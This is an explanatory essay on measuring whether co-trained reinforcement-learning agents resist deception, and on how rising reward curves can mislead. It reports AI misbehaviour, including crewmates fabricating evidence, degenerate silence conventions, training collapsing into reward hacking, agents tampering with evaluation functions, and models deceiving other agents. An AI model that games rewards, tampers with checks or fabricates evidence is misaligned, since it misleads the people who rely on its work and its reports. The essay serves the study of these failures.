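# Reward Hacking or Real Robustness: Measuring Whether Agents Trained Together Resist Deception

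## What is being trained and what is being claimed

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that behaviour that leads to high rewards becomes more common. Multi-agent reinforcement learning does this with several programs, or agents, that share an environment such as a market, a road network or a game. In some of these environments, one agent can gain reward by misleading another, and a designer may hope that the misled agents will learn to recognise the deception. The first evidence of this is often a rise in their average reward, but reward can rise for many reasons, several of them unrelated to recognising deception.

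### One episode of a hidden-role game

Researchers often test agents in social deduction games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, where some players hide their role and the others try to identify them. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a small version of Among Us in which five players move around a grid of rooms. Four are crewmates with chores to finish, and one is an imposter who wins by killing crewmates.

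The environment assigns roles at the start of the game. In this example, Red is the imposter and Green, Blue, Yellow and Purple are the crew. Red knows everyone's role, while each crewmate knows only its own. Players see only what happens in the room they are in, and a crewmate doing a task sees nothing for a few time steps. Red finds Green doing a task with nobody else around and kills it. Purple walks in, finds the body and reports it, which starts a discussion. The players take turns speaking, twice each. Red claims it saw Blue leave the room, and Blue denies it. Yellow was busy elsewhere and has only these two statements to judge by.

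Then everyone votes, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. If that player is Red, the crew wins and its reward is +1. If it is Blue, play resumes with Red against Yellow and Purple. If Red then kills one of them, only one crewmate is left, so Red wins under the rules and the crew gets −1. The crew can also earn the +1 by finishing all its tasks, without anyone having worked out who Red is.

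An episode is one run through the game, from the dealing of roles to the final reward. Yellow's policy assigns a probability to each thing it could do or say next, given everything it has seen, heard and done so far. The training reward is the number that the learning algorithm maximizes, as a proxy for what the designers want. The average reward is the mean over many episodes. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, a crew that wins 60% of its games has an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and a crew that wins 70% has an average reward of 0.4. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm changes the policy to make the actions that came before a win more probable. But a win doesn't show which of those actions were good. Sarkar and colleagues point out that a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote for the wrong player and win because the others voted well. Designers therefore often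 add smaller rewards along the way, such as for finishing a task, a practice known as reward shaping.

Yellow is the listener here, the agent whose resistance to deception is in question, and Red is the deceiver. In co-training, both learn at once, so each one's opponents and partners change as it learns. Self-play is co-training in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. In games with unequal roles, each side can instead train against earlier versions of the other. Either way, the crew's average reward depends on the imposter as well as the crew. An average of 0.4 against an imposter with thousands of games behind it is a much greater achievement than the same average against one that has barely learned to form a sentence.

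### Reward hacking

The training reward in this game pays for winning. If what the designers want is a crew that can handle lies, then winning is a proxy for it, and proxies can come apart from the thing they stand for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this can happen. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average value of a policy $\pi$ under the training reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average value under the true one. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

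$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the training reward and makes the real outcome worse. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, no set of cleaned rooms scores higher than a set the owner prefers, so leaving the kitchen out of the reward does no harm.

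That second case is a lucky exception. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may randomize between actions, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Nearly any imperfect training reward is therefore hackable in principle, so we learn very little about a particular run from knowing that its reward is hackable. A reward counts as hackable if some switch between possible policies would raise it while lowering the true reward, whether or not the training algorithm finds that switch.

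*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive and that a useful one needs a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting alternative: a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a listener, the natural reference is the policy it had before co-training began.

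Neither definition quite fits the job of judging a training run. A listener's average reward could double while its ability to tell truth from lies stayed the same. Comparing the listener before and after training would show that nothing got worse, so neither definition would count this as reward hacking, yet it would be false to claim that the listener had learned to resist deception. It is more useful to define reward hacking as raising the training reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Trained systems do this in practice. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave language-model agents multi-step tasks with available shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function used in the evaluation, and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

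### Deception

Deception is behaviour that tends to give another agent a false belief to the deceiver's advantage, through lies, misleading truths, vagueness or silence. Researchers disagree about whether the deceiver must intend the result and how much besides outright lying the term should cover.

The definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) requires intent. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates this definition as three conditions: the deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision, the target has a false belief about some proposition, and the deceiver does not itself believe that proposition. The paper illustrates them with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this and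 decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the signaller is weak. The signaller receives a reward of 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for acting according to its type, which for a weak signaller means retreating. If the opponent attacks only when the signaller retreats, a weak signaller receives 1 for retreating honestly and 2 for defending. It therefore defends, and the opponent treats it as strong. This meets all three conditions without any verbal statement.

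"Intent" is less psychological here than it sounds. On this account, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently had it observed it to be false. It intends an outcome, roughly, if it would be content to switch to another policy were the outcome guaranteed anyway. Both definitions depend on how the agent would behave in a changed game. That is hard to establish for a large trained network, because it may require working out what policy training would have produced under different conditions.

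*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) uses a definition of deception that doesn't require intent, borrowed from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. To exclude simple errors, the paper looks for three signs: the signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. Separating deception from error matters in co-training because an imposter early in training may produce false statements simply because it produces all kinds of statements, and a listener that ignores them has learned to ignore noise. A definition without intent is more practical for testing what the listener can withstand, because the message's effects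 matter more there than the sender's aims.

Most recent work includes vagueness and silence among the forms of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) divides deceptive output into fabrication, omission, and pragmatic distortion, meaning true statements that mislead by framing or emphasis. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) uses a similar scheme of false claims, evasive wording and concealment to judge agents' reports to users. It sensibly counts leaving something out as deceptive only if the agent already knew it and the report implied completeness or otherwise called for it.

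In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) use a definition of deception that they acknowledge is broader than that of Ward and colleagues. In their game, four agents choose among four rooms, one of them a death room, and only one agent knows which. They count that agent as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others, so merely leaving someone uninformed qualifies. The definition greatly affects the measured rate. Grok 4.6 deceived in 100% of its runs under the broad definition, but 69% of those runs fell in a category that covers staying silent or going along with a plan that sent another agent to the death room. Without that category, its rate would be about 31%.

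It makes sense to count a broad range of methods as deception, provided that they result in a false belief. Instead of inventing something about Blue, Red could have said truthfully that Blue had passed through the room some time before the killing, or kept quiet about its own movements, and Yellow might have reached the same wrong conclusion. A listener that catches only outright lies can still be misled in these ways, and the usual tests would not reveal it. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test fabrication, nine test omission and only three touch on misleading truths.

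Honest players can also have reason to be vague. In Avalon, Merlin is a good player who secretly learns who most of the evil players are. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) explains that even if the good side wins its missions, an evil player may still win the game for their side by guessing who Merlin is. Merlin therefore has good reason to hint rather than speak plainly, and a listener that discounts every hint will miss the best information available.

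### Deception resistance

Deception resistance means reaching correct beliefs and making good decisions when others deceive, while still using honest information. If Yellow disbelieves everybody, Yellow rejects Red's story about Blue but also Purple's truthful report about the body. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) borrows a term from psychology, epistemic vigilance, for the capacity to assess both a message and its source. The paper states that vigilance "is not distrust", since an agent that gives way less often may be giving way less often to everyone. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) likewise scores robustness against misinformation and receptiveness to correct guidance separately.

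The gap between the two can be large. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained language models on examples of resisting persuasion only. By the obvious measure this worked very well: the rate at which an adversary could argue Llama-3.1-70B into misinformation fell from 61% to 15%. On a test set in which half the persuasion was correct, however, the models trained this way resisted all of it and did poorly. A third test asked trivia questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?". The original model dropped from 73% correct to 40% when challenged. The model trained only to resist hardly moved, from 43.9% to 43.5%, which looks like admirable steadiness until one notices how much it got wrong before anybody challenged it. (Its accuracy also varied enormously between the three training runs, so the exact figure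 deserves little weight.)

Casey and colleagues may have seen the same drawback between agents. In the runs where the informed agent gave true warnings about the death room, 44% of the agents that voiced scepticism about a warning later entered the room, compared with 21% of those that voiced none. This is a correlation, and the sceptics may have differed in other ways.

### What has been learned?

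Suppose a team trains listeners and deceivers together, the listeners' average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the team claims that the listeners have learned to resist deception. At least six explanations are consistent with that increase.

1. The listener has become better at telling deceptive messages from honest ones.
2. The deceiver has become weaker, so that the same listener now wins more often.
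3. The agents have settled on a convention, a habit that works only while everyone follows it, as when crewmates in the experiments of Sarkar and colleagues stayed silent and voted out whoever spoke.
4. The listener has become suspicious of everyone, which defeats lies at the price of honest information.
5. The listener has found something that the scorer or a shaping reward pays for and that requires no better judgement of what others tell it.
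6. The listener has improved at parts of the task that involve no deception, such as finishing its chores before the imposter can do much harm.

These explanations can all be true of one run, to different degrees, and not all of them are reward hacking. A listener that exploits a flaw in the scorer is hacking by any definition. A crew that finishes its chores faster does win more games, which is a success if the designers only wanted wins. If the deceiver has weakened, the listener may not have changed at all. But the team claimed resistance to deception, and that is true only if the listener has become better at telling deceptive messages from honest ones.

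## What a rising reward curve can and cannot show

A reward curve plots average reward against training time. Suppose again that the crew's curve climbs from 0.2 to 0.4, meaning that its win rate rises from 60% to 70%. These are averages over games that differ in map, number of chores and imposter skill. Writing the average as a sum makes it easier to see what could have changed it.

Let $\pi_t$ be the crew's policy at time $t$, and let $\sigma_t^k$ be the $k$-th imposter in the pool of opponents at that time (often there is only one). Let $e$ stand for a type of episode, such as a game on a small map with four chores each. If $w_t(e,k)$ is the share of episodes of type $e$ against opponent $k$, and $V_e(\pi,\sigma)$ is the mean reward that crew $\pi$ earns against imposter $\sigma$ in such episodes, then the average reward is

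$$\bar R_t=\sum_{e,k} w_t(e,k)\,V_e(\pi_t,\sigma_t^k).$$

Between an early point in training (0) and a later one (1), the change in average reward splits exactly into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\bar R_1-\bar R_0={}&\underbrace{\sum_{e,k} w_0(e,k)\left[V_e(\pi_1,\sigma_0^k)-V_e(\pi_0,\sigma_0^k)\right]}_{\text{crew}}\\&+\underbrace{\sum_{e,k} w_0(e,k)\left[V_e(\pi_1,\sigma_1^k)-V_e(\pi_1,\sigma_0^k)\right]}_{\text{imposter}}\\&+\underbrace{\sum_{e,k}\left[w_1(e,k)-w_0(e,k)\right]V_e(\pi_1,\sigma_1^k)}_{\text{mix}}\end{aligned}$$

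The crew part is the reward the later crew would have gained against the earlier imposters. The imposter part is the reward the crew gained or lost because the imposters changed. The mix part comes from playing some kinds of game, or some opponents, more often than before. The crew part includes deception resistance along with everything else the crew has learned, such as finishing its chores faster.

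A training log can't show this split, because the later crew never played against the earlier imposter. The two invented runs below produce the same reward curve.

| Crew's win rate | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Early crew against early imposter | 60% | 60% |
| Later crew against early imposter | 60% | 85% |
| Later crew against later imposter | 70% | 70% |

In run A the crew is no better against the early imposter, and the whole rise falls in the imposter part. In run B the crew gained 25 points and a better imposter took back 15. The log contains only the top and bottom rows, which are identical. (The split also depends on which side one replaces first. A crew that has learned to counter only the later imposter's tricks would show no gain against the early one, so it is worth running the early crew against the later imposter as well.)

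The imposter's contribution to a rising reward curve can be very large. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), a language agent won 56.59% of its games against an opponent that moved at random and nearly 50% against itself. Against a search program that looks ahead by simulating the rest of the game, it won between 5.40% and 35.24%, depending on how many simulations the program could run. Weakening the program would have raised the agent's win rate by almost 30 points without any change to the agent.

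A change in the mix of opponents can also raise the average reward, even if the policy stays the same. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that one trained policy for the card game Big 2 won 80.5% of its games against a random player, 50.2% against a greedy one and 32.5% against a fixed strategy named Smart. Its average win rate would be 54.4% if it played each opponent equally often, but about 65% if it played 60% of its games against the random player and 20% against each of the others.

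Some training schedules deliberately change the mix of opponents. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), agents played a random opponent for the first 250,000 time steps and randomly chosen earlier versions of themselves after that. The reward curve from such a run is likely to dip at the switch for reasons unrelated to learning. After the switch, an agent that keeps improving will win more than half its games because most of its opponents are older, weaker versions of itself. Win rates also depend on the type of episode. Sarkar and colleagues found that their crews won considerably more often when the game had more crewmates, since a larger crew can survive voting out the wrong player, and less often when there were more chores to finish.

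### One model in every role

When a single model plays both sides of a zero-sum game, its average reward carries no information about its skill. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, so in every game $\tau$ the rewards of the two sides satisfy $R_A(\tau)+R_B(\tau)=0$. The model collects both rewards, and its average is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_A(\tau)+R_B(\tau)\right]=0$$

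for any policy whatever. A model that moves at random and a model that plays perfectly both score zero.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The model's win rate against its own version from 16 training steps earlier was 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. This kind of training still raised the average score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, so a flat win rate does not show that a model is learning nothing.

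For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, and its win rate rose from 0% to 37.5% to 62.5%. They interpret this rise as the model learning to exploit that opponent. The win rates alone don't establish this, since a model that was really improving would also beat a fixed opponent more often. Their better evidence is that training against Gemini produced smaller gains on the outside tests. Those tests measured reasoning, not resistance to deception, but they show that a model's win rate can rise more steeply even though it learned less of what its designers wanted.

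A flat average can also hide a change in how the games end. A draw gives both sides a reward of 0, and *GameSmith* (2026) reports that on the same three games the share of draws rose from about 10% to between 25% and 31% during training, while the average reward stayed at zero. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about judging when training has finished. The average can equal its ideal value when one player always wins, or when both repeat the same action and tie every time, and a skilled opponent could exploit either pattern. Conversely, the agents in one experiment had learned near-optimal play although their rewards had not fully settled.

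In a zero-sum game, plotting a separate reward curve for each role shows which side is gaining, but not whether that side improved or the other got worse. If the crew's average reward rises by 0.2, the imposter's falls by 0.2 in either case.

In hidden-role games, the two teams' average rewards cancel, but the rewards of all the players don't, because the teams differ in size. If the four crewmates in Among Us average $r$ each, the imposter averages $-r$, and the average over all five players is $(4r-r)/5=0.6r$. If someone trained one model in all five roles and logged this average, it would rise whenever the crew won more often, even if the only change was that the imposter had become worse.

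In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a single model, Qwen-3-4B, for every player in Werewolf, a game in which a few werewolves who know one another hide among villagers who don't know anyone else's role. Players received a reward of 1 if their side won and 0 if it lost, with a discount for anyone eliminated early. Over training, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

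One side always wins, so the win rate of the villagers, who are the listeners here, fell from about 45% to about 28%. How to interpret that fall depends on which model played the villagers. In a related negotiation experiment, Jiang and colleagues noted that scores can't keep rising for two participants with opposed goals, so they tested the trained model against the untrained one. They say they evaluated Werewolf in the same way, which suggests that trained werewolves faced untrained villagers. If so, the result shows that the model became better at playing werewolf, but its skill as a villager remains unmeasured. If the trained model played both sides, its deceivers improved more than its listeners, though the listeners could also have improved. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often trained villagers beat a fixed set of werewolves, which one would need to know to tell whether the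 listeners improved.

They do report that villagers who survived to the end of the game recognised deception in 51% of interactions, compared with 34% for those who were eliminated. But the question is whether trained villagers do better than untrained ones, and this compares survivors with eliminated villagers. It is also weak evidence about cause, since a villager may survive for many reasons.

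The training method gives another reason for caution. The only reward comes at the end of the game, and the algorithm assigns it to everything the winners said, so even a rambling or thoughtless speech earns credit if its speaker's side wins. Jiang and colleagues started from games by human experts, had GPT-5 cancel the credit for poor speeches, and stopped training when too many speeches failed this check. Without these measures, they write, training collapsed into severe reward hacking. The total reward available for winning does not show this, because every game has a winner, even one between two incompetent teams.

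### The Red Queen problem

Biologists have faced the same difficulty. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen found that groups of species go extinct at a roughly constant rate, as though millions of years of adaptation had made them no better at surviving. His explanation was that each species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also adapting. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

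The problem also arises when programs evolve against each other. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved robot predators and prey and explained how to interpret their fitness, which serves as the reward. If the prey's fitness rises, either the prey have improved or the predators have regressed. If neither side's fitness changes, both may have stagnated or both may have improved at the same pace.

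A third possibility is that the two sides are cycling through the same strategies. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, showed this with two populations of rock-paper-scissors players. Each player had fixed probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors, and the players that scored best against the other population were the most likely to reproduce. When one population came to favour rock, the other evolved towards paper, which gave scissors an advantage, and so on. After about 40 generations the populations were back where they had started. Selection favoured players who did better against their current opponents in every generation, but neither population improved over the whole cycle.

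A similar cycle could occur in Among Us. The imposter learns to accuse somebody before anyone else speaks, so the crew learns to distrust the first accuser. The imposter then waits and backs up somebody else's accusation. The crew learns to distrust those who join in and stops worrying about first accusers, so the imposter goes back to speaking first. The crew's reward rises each time it adapts, and an observer who looks at one of those rises might well conclude that the crew is learning to detect lies.

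Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of fitness against current opponents "effectively meaningless". That is fair when both sides keep learning, but a little strong for reinforcement learning, where one side often stays frozen for a while. The other side's gains during that time are real progress against the frozen opponent.

Cliff and Miller proposed a better plot in 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run, the researcher plays the best individual of each generation against the best opponent of every earlier generation and shades a grid by the results. Steady progress should produce a smooth gradient, because later individuals beat older opponents by wider margins. Regular cycling should produce diagonal bands.

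Of the 22 plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found in published work, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. None showed regular bands. In their own experiments, a tartan pattern could come from either irregular cycling or random drift, so telling these causes apart requires other evidence.

Training against a store of old opponents is a common defence against cycling, but improving against old opponents doesn't guarantee improvement against new ones. Simione and Nolfi recount an earlier experiment in which robots evolved against an archive of all past opponents. The robots kept improving against the archive but were less effective than robots evolved without one.

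### How the Among Us crew learned to listen and speak

Sarkar and colleagues' Among Us experiment produced a badly misleading reward curve, and they made a serious attempt to overcome this problem. Each player is a copy of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that chooses the player's moves and writes what the player says. The main test uses a 2 × 2 grid of rooms, with four chores for each crewmate. Crewmates receive +1 or −1 at the end of the game and small rewards for finishing chores. A penalty for drifting too far from the original language model keeps their speech in English.

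None of this teaches a crewmate much about conversation, so the researchers added two training signals based on a survey. Before the discussion and between messages, the environment prompts each living crewmate to say whom it would vote out at that moment and records the probability the crewmate assigns to each player. The answers don't affect the game.

The listening loss trains a crewmate to name the right player. If $q$ is the correct vote and $\tau_t^i$ is everything crewmate $i$ has seen, heard and done up to time $t$, the loss is

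$$L_L=-\log \pi(q\mid\tau_t^i).$$

Training reduces this loss. If Yellow gives Red, the true imposter, a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39, and at 0.8 the loss is about 0.22. The imposter's identity is available from the environment, so nobody has to label messages as true or false.

The speaking reward pays for messages that help the others reach the right answer. Let $B_t$ be the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates assign to the true imposter after a message, and $B_{t'}$ the same sum at the previous survey. The speaker receives

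$$r_t^s=B_t-B_{t'}.$$

Suppose Blue, Yellow and Purple put the probability that Red is the imposter at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before Purple speaks, and at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 afterwards. The sum rises from 0.9 to 1.3, so Purple receives a reward of 0.4 before any scaling. The imposter's reward has the opposite sign, so it gains by moving the crew's beliefs away from the truth.

Sarkar and colleagues trained some crews without parts of the method to find out what each part contributed, and tested every crew against the same frozen imposter. The original model won less than 20% of its games, as did a version with 7 billion parameters. Plain reinforcement learning, with rewards only for winning and for chores, did much better than either. Adding the listening loss raised the win rate by another large amount, and adding the speaking reward raised it by a smaller amount. The full method won twice as often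 as plain reinforcement learning.

The crew trained by plain reinforcement learning shows that reward can rise without the intended skill. It won far more games than the original model but struggled to work out who the imposter was. When the researchers started this training from a model that had already learned to identify imposters, the crewmates soon lost that ability and voted for every player with equal probability.

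The gain from the full method is much better evidence. The imposter and the mix of games were the same for every crew, so the difference must come from how the crew played. But the gain doesn't measure deception resistance. The frozen imposter had been trained only to predict who the imposter was, not to mislead anyone. A crewmate can also identify the imposter from what it has seen, without judging anybody's testimony. Accuracy rose from 20% to 62% in a version of the model trained on the listening loss alone, using games in which players moved at random and the untrained model wrote the messages. Those messages were often unfocused, so most of the improvement probably came from better use of the crewmate's own observations.

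### Crews that stopped talking

In earlier attempts, Sarkar and colleagues let all four crewmates learn at once. Some crews stopped speaking. Crewmates produced empty lines on their turns, so only the imposter spoke, and the crew voted out whoever had spoken. Other crews stayed in the starting room, where they would either witness a murder or see someone leave, and they voted out whoever left. These crews won almost every game in the first round of training.

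Both strategies are conventions, like a password. Silence contains no information about who killed whom. It identified the imposter only because the imposter didn't know to keep quiet. An imposter that learned to say nothing would look like everybody else, and the crew would have little other way to identify it, because crew members had also stopped discussing evidence and listening to one another. These crews had the best reward curves of the whole project.

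The researchers removed the conventions by freezing one crewmate, so that it kept the behaviour it had before this stage of training. If three crewmates fall silent while the frozen one keeps talking, there are two speakers, one of them innocent, and a crew that votes out a speaker at random will choose wrongly half the time. Staying in the first room fails in the same way if the frozen crewmate leaves. Because these shortcuts worked less well, the other crewmates had more to gain from discussing what they had seen.

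Freezing a crewmate does not prevent strategies that depend on a naive imposter. To address these, Sarkar and colleagues trained a new imposter against the current crew, then a new crew against that imposter, and repeated the process. After a few rounds, the crew's win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the run. This is equivalent to an average reward of 0.02 to 0.12, which would look poor on a graph beside the silent crews' nearly perfect scores. But it is a far more impressive result, because these crews faced imposters trained specifically to beat them.

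Sarkar and colleagues conclude that their crews are robust to adversarial imposters. This seems right if robustness means winning the game, at least against imposters built from the same small model by the same method. The claim that the crews resist deception is weaker, because a crew can also win by finishing its chores or because someone witnessed the murder. The retrained imposters imitated the crewmates' way of talking and accused others in return, and this sometimes worked. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support whatever other players claimed, and so occasionally supported the imposter. Like Yellow, these crewmates have only other players' statements to go on, so they most need to resist deception.

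The final crews also lied, often making up whatever evidence was most likely to persuade the others to vote out the right player. In one sample game, Yellow found Purple's body in room (2,0). Green, a crewmate, said the body was in room (1,0) and that Red had killed Blue, who was alive and taking part in the discussion. The crew voted out Red, who was in fact the imposter.

Training would encourage crewmates to fabricate evidence because the speaking reward increases when the others believe more strongly that Red is the imposter, and an invented story about Red can achieve that as well as a true one. The researchers regard this habit as potentially dangerous outside the game and suggest training for truthfulness in future. It is also a problem for anyone hoping that the listeners will learn to detect lies. Both crewmates and the imposter fabricate evidence, and the crewmates' fabrications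 often point to the right player, so a listener that rejected every false statement would sometimes vote worse than one that believed them.

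## How reward shaping changes what agents learn

Most intermediate rewards can have side effects like the invented evidence in Among Us. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes one well-understood exception, a kind of reward shaping that can speed up learning without changing which policies are best.

The designer first gives every state $s$ of the environment a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

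$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. With no discounting ($\gamma=1$), an agent gains 3 by moving from a state with potential 6 to one with potential 9, and loses 3 by moving back.

To see why this is harmless, add up everything the agent earns, where $r_t$ is its ordinary reward at step $t$:

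$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The agent can't influence its starting state $s_0$, so shaping changes the total by the same amount whatever the agent does. In a game that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, so the agent gives back at the end whatever shaping reward it has built up.

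Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now earn $(-1+3)-1=1$, so the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by arriving. If the bonus is instead the difference between potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, each step back loses an extra 3. The round trip then earns −2, the same as without shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the first problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

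Klassen notes that the shift applies to every policy, not just the best ones. The shaped and unshaped rewards therefore rank all policies identically, which makes potential-based shaping one of the rare exceptions to the finding by Skalse and colleagues that nearly every pair of rewards is hackable. But the shaped reward also keeps any fault in the original. If a crew can win by rushing through its chores and ignoring the discussion, that policy ranks as high after shaping as before.

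*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also includes the converse result that any change lacking the potential-based form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the change only multiplies the whole reward by a positive number. Such a change has no general guarantee of safety, but a designer who knows the environment well may still be able to show that a particular bonus is safe there.

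### Shaping with several learners

With several learners, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent could gain by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, however many of the agents receive it. The proof holds the other agents' policies fixed and shows that shaping changes all of an agent's possible total rewards by the same amount, so its best reply to the others stays the same.

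A game can have many equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents reach because it changes what they try early in training. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe state worth 9 and a risky one where both agents get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. The game's three equilibria are playing safe and the two ways of matching.

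Without shaping, the agents learned to match in 72% of runs. With potentials that favoured matching, they learned to match in every run. With potentials that favoured the mismatch, they never learned to match and settled for the safe state, which is a worse equilibrium. Even these potentials couldn't make the mismatch an equilibrium.

An ordinary bonus can change what agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko gave one group of agents a bonus of 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for reaching the mismatch. With the original rewards of $-10$ for a mismatch and $10$ for a match included, a mismatch was now worth $10+30-10=30$ and a match $10+10=20$, compared with 9 for playing safe. These agents earned high training reward but learned to fail at the original task.

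Which equilibrium a crew reaches matters a great deal for deception. Agents gain nothing by sending informative messages if nobody listens, or by listening if no messages are informative. A crew can get stuck in this equilibrium even if one with more communication would serve it better. Potential-based shaping could push a crew into it or help it get out, and the theorem would hold in both cases.

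When the potential depends on what other agents believe, it changes during training as those beliefs change. But the earlier proofs assume a fixed potential, as Devlin and Kudenko point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. The speaking reward in Among Us resembles a potential-based term because it is the difference between two totals of the crew's beliefs. However, each speaker receives only the changes that follow its own messages, so the terms don't cancel.

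### A bonus for every accusation

An obvious way to train a listener is to give it a bonus for each accusation it makes or each deceiver it catches. The designer wants the listener to keep this bonus, but a bonus it keeps changes which policies are best. The listener would not keep the bonus if it were written as a potential, with $\Phi(s)$ as the number of accusations so far. Each accusation would earn 1, but the final state must have a potential of zero, so a listener that made five accusations would lose 5 when the game ended.

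Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same mistake in robot soccer. A designer who wants the robot to score adds a reward for getting the ball, and the robot can then earn more by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring. Similarly, a listener that gets a bonus for every accusation can collect it by accusing the same player on every turn.

Paying only for correct accusations removes the most blatant version of this, but it leaves the question of what a wrong accusation should cost. Suppose the listener gets +1 for accusing a deceiver, $-\lambda$ for accusing an honest player and 0 for accusing nobody. If it thinks a player is deceptive with probability $p$, an accusation is worth on average

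$$p-\lambda(1-p),$$

which is positive when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the listener should accuse anyone who is more likely than not to be deceptive. With $\lambda=3$, it should wait until it is 75% sure. With $\lambda=0$, the threshold is zero, so it should accuse everyone.

At the start of a five-player game, Yellow faces four other players, one of whom is the imposter. A selective policy that accuses the imposter in 60% of games and each innocent player in 10% would earn an average reward of $0.6-0.3\lambda$, while accusing all four players would earn $1-3\lambda$.

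| Cost of a false accusation ($\lambda$) | Selective policy | Accuse everyone | Accuse nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | **1.00** | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | **0.70** | 0 |
| 1 | **0.30** | −2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.30 | −8.00 | **0** |

With no penalty, a listener could raise its average reward from 0.6 to 1 by accusing everyone instead of using its judgement. Accusing everyone remains better than accusing selectively until the penalty $\lambda$ reaches about 0.15. If the penalty is too large, silence becomes the best of the three policies. Yellow is equally good at telling imposters from crewmates in every row of the selective column, so the penalty determines how readily it should accuse without improving its judgement.

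The right behaviour also depends on how common deception is in training. If 60% of messages are deceptive and $\lambda=1$, a listener that can't tell deceptive messages from honest ones should reject every message. It would then do badly among mostly honest agents.

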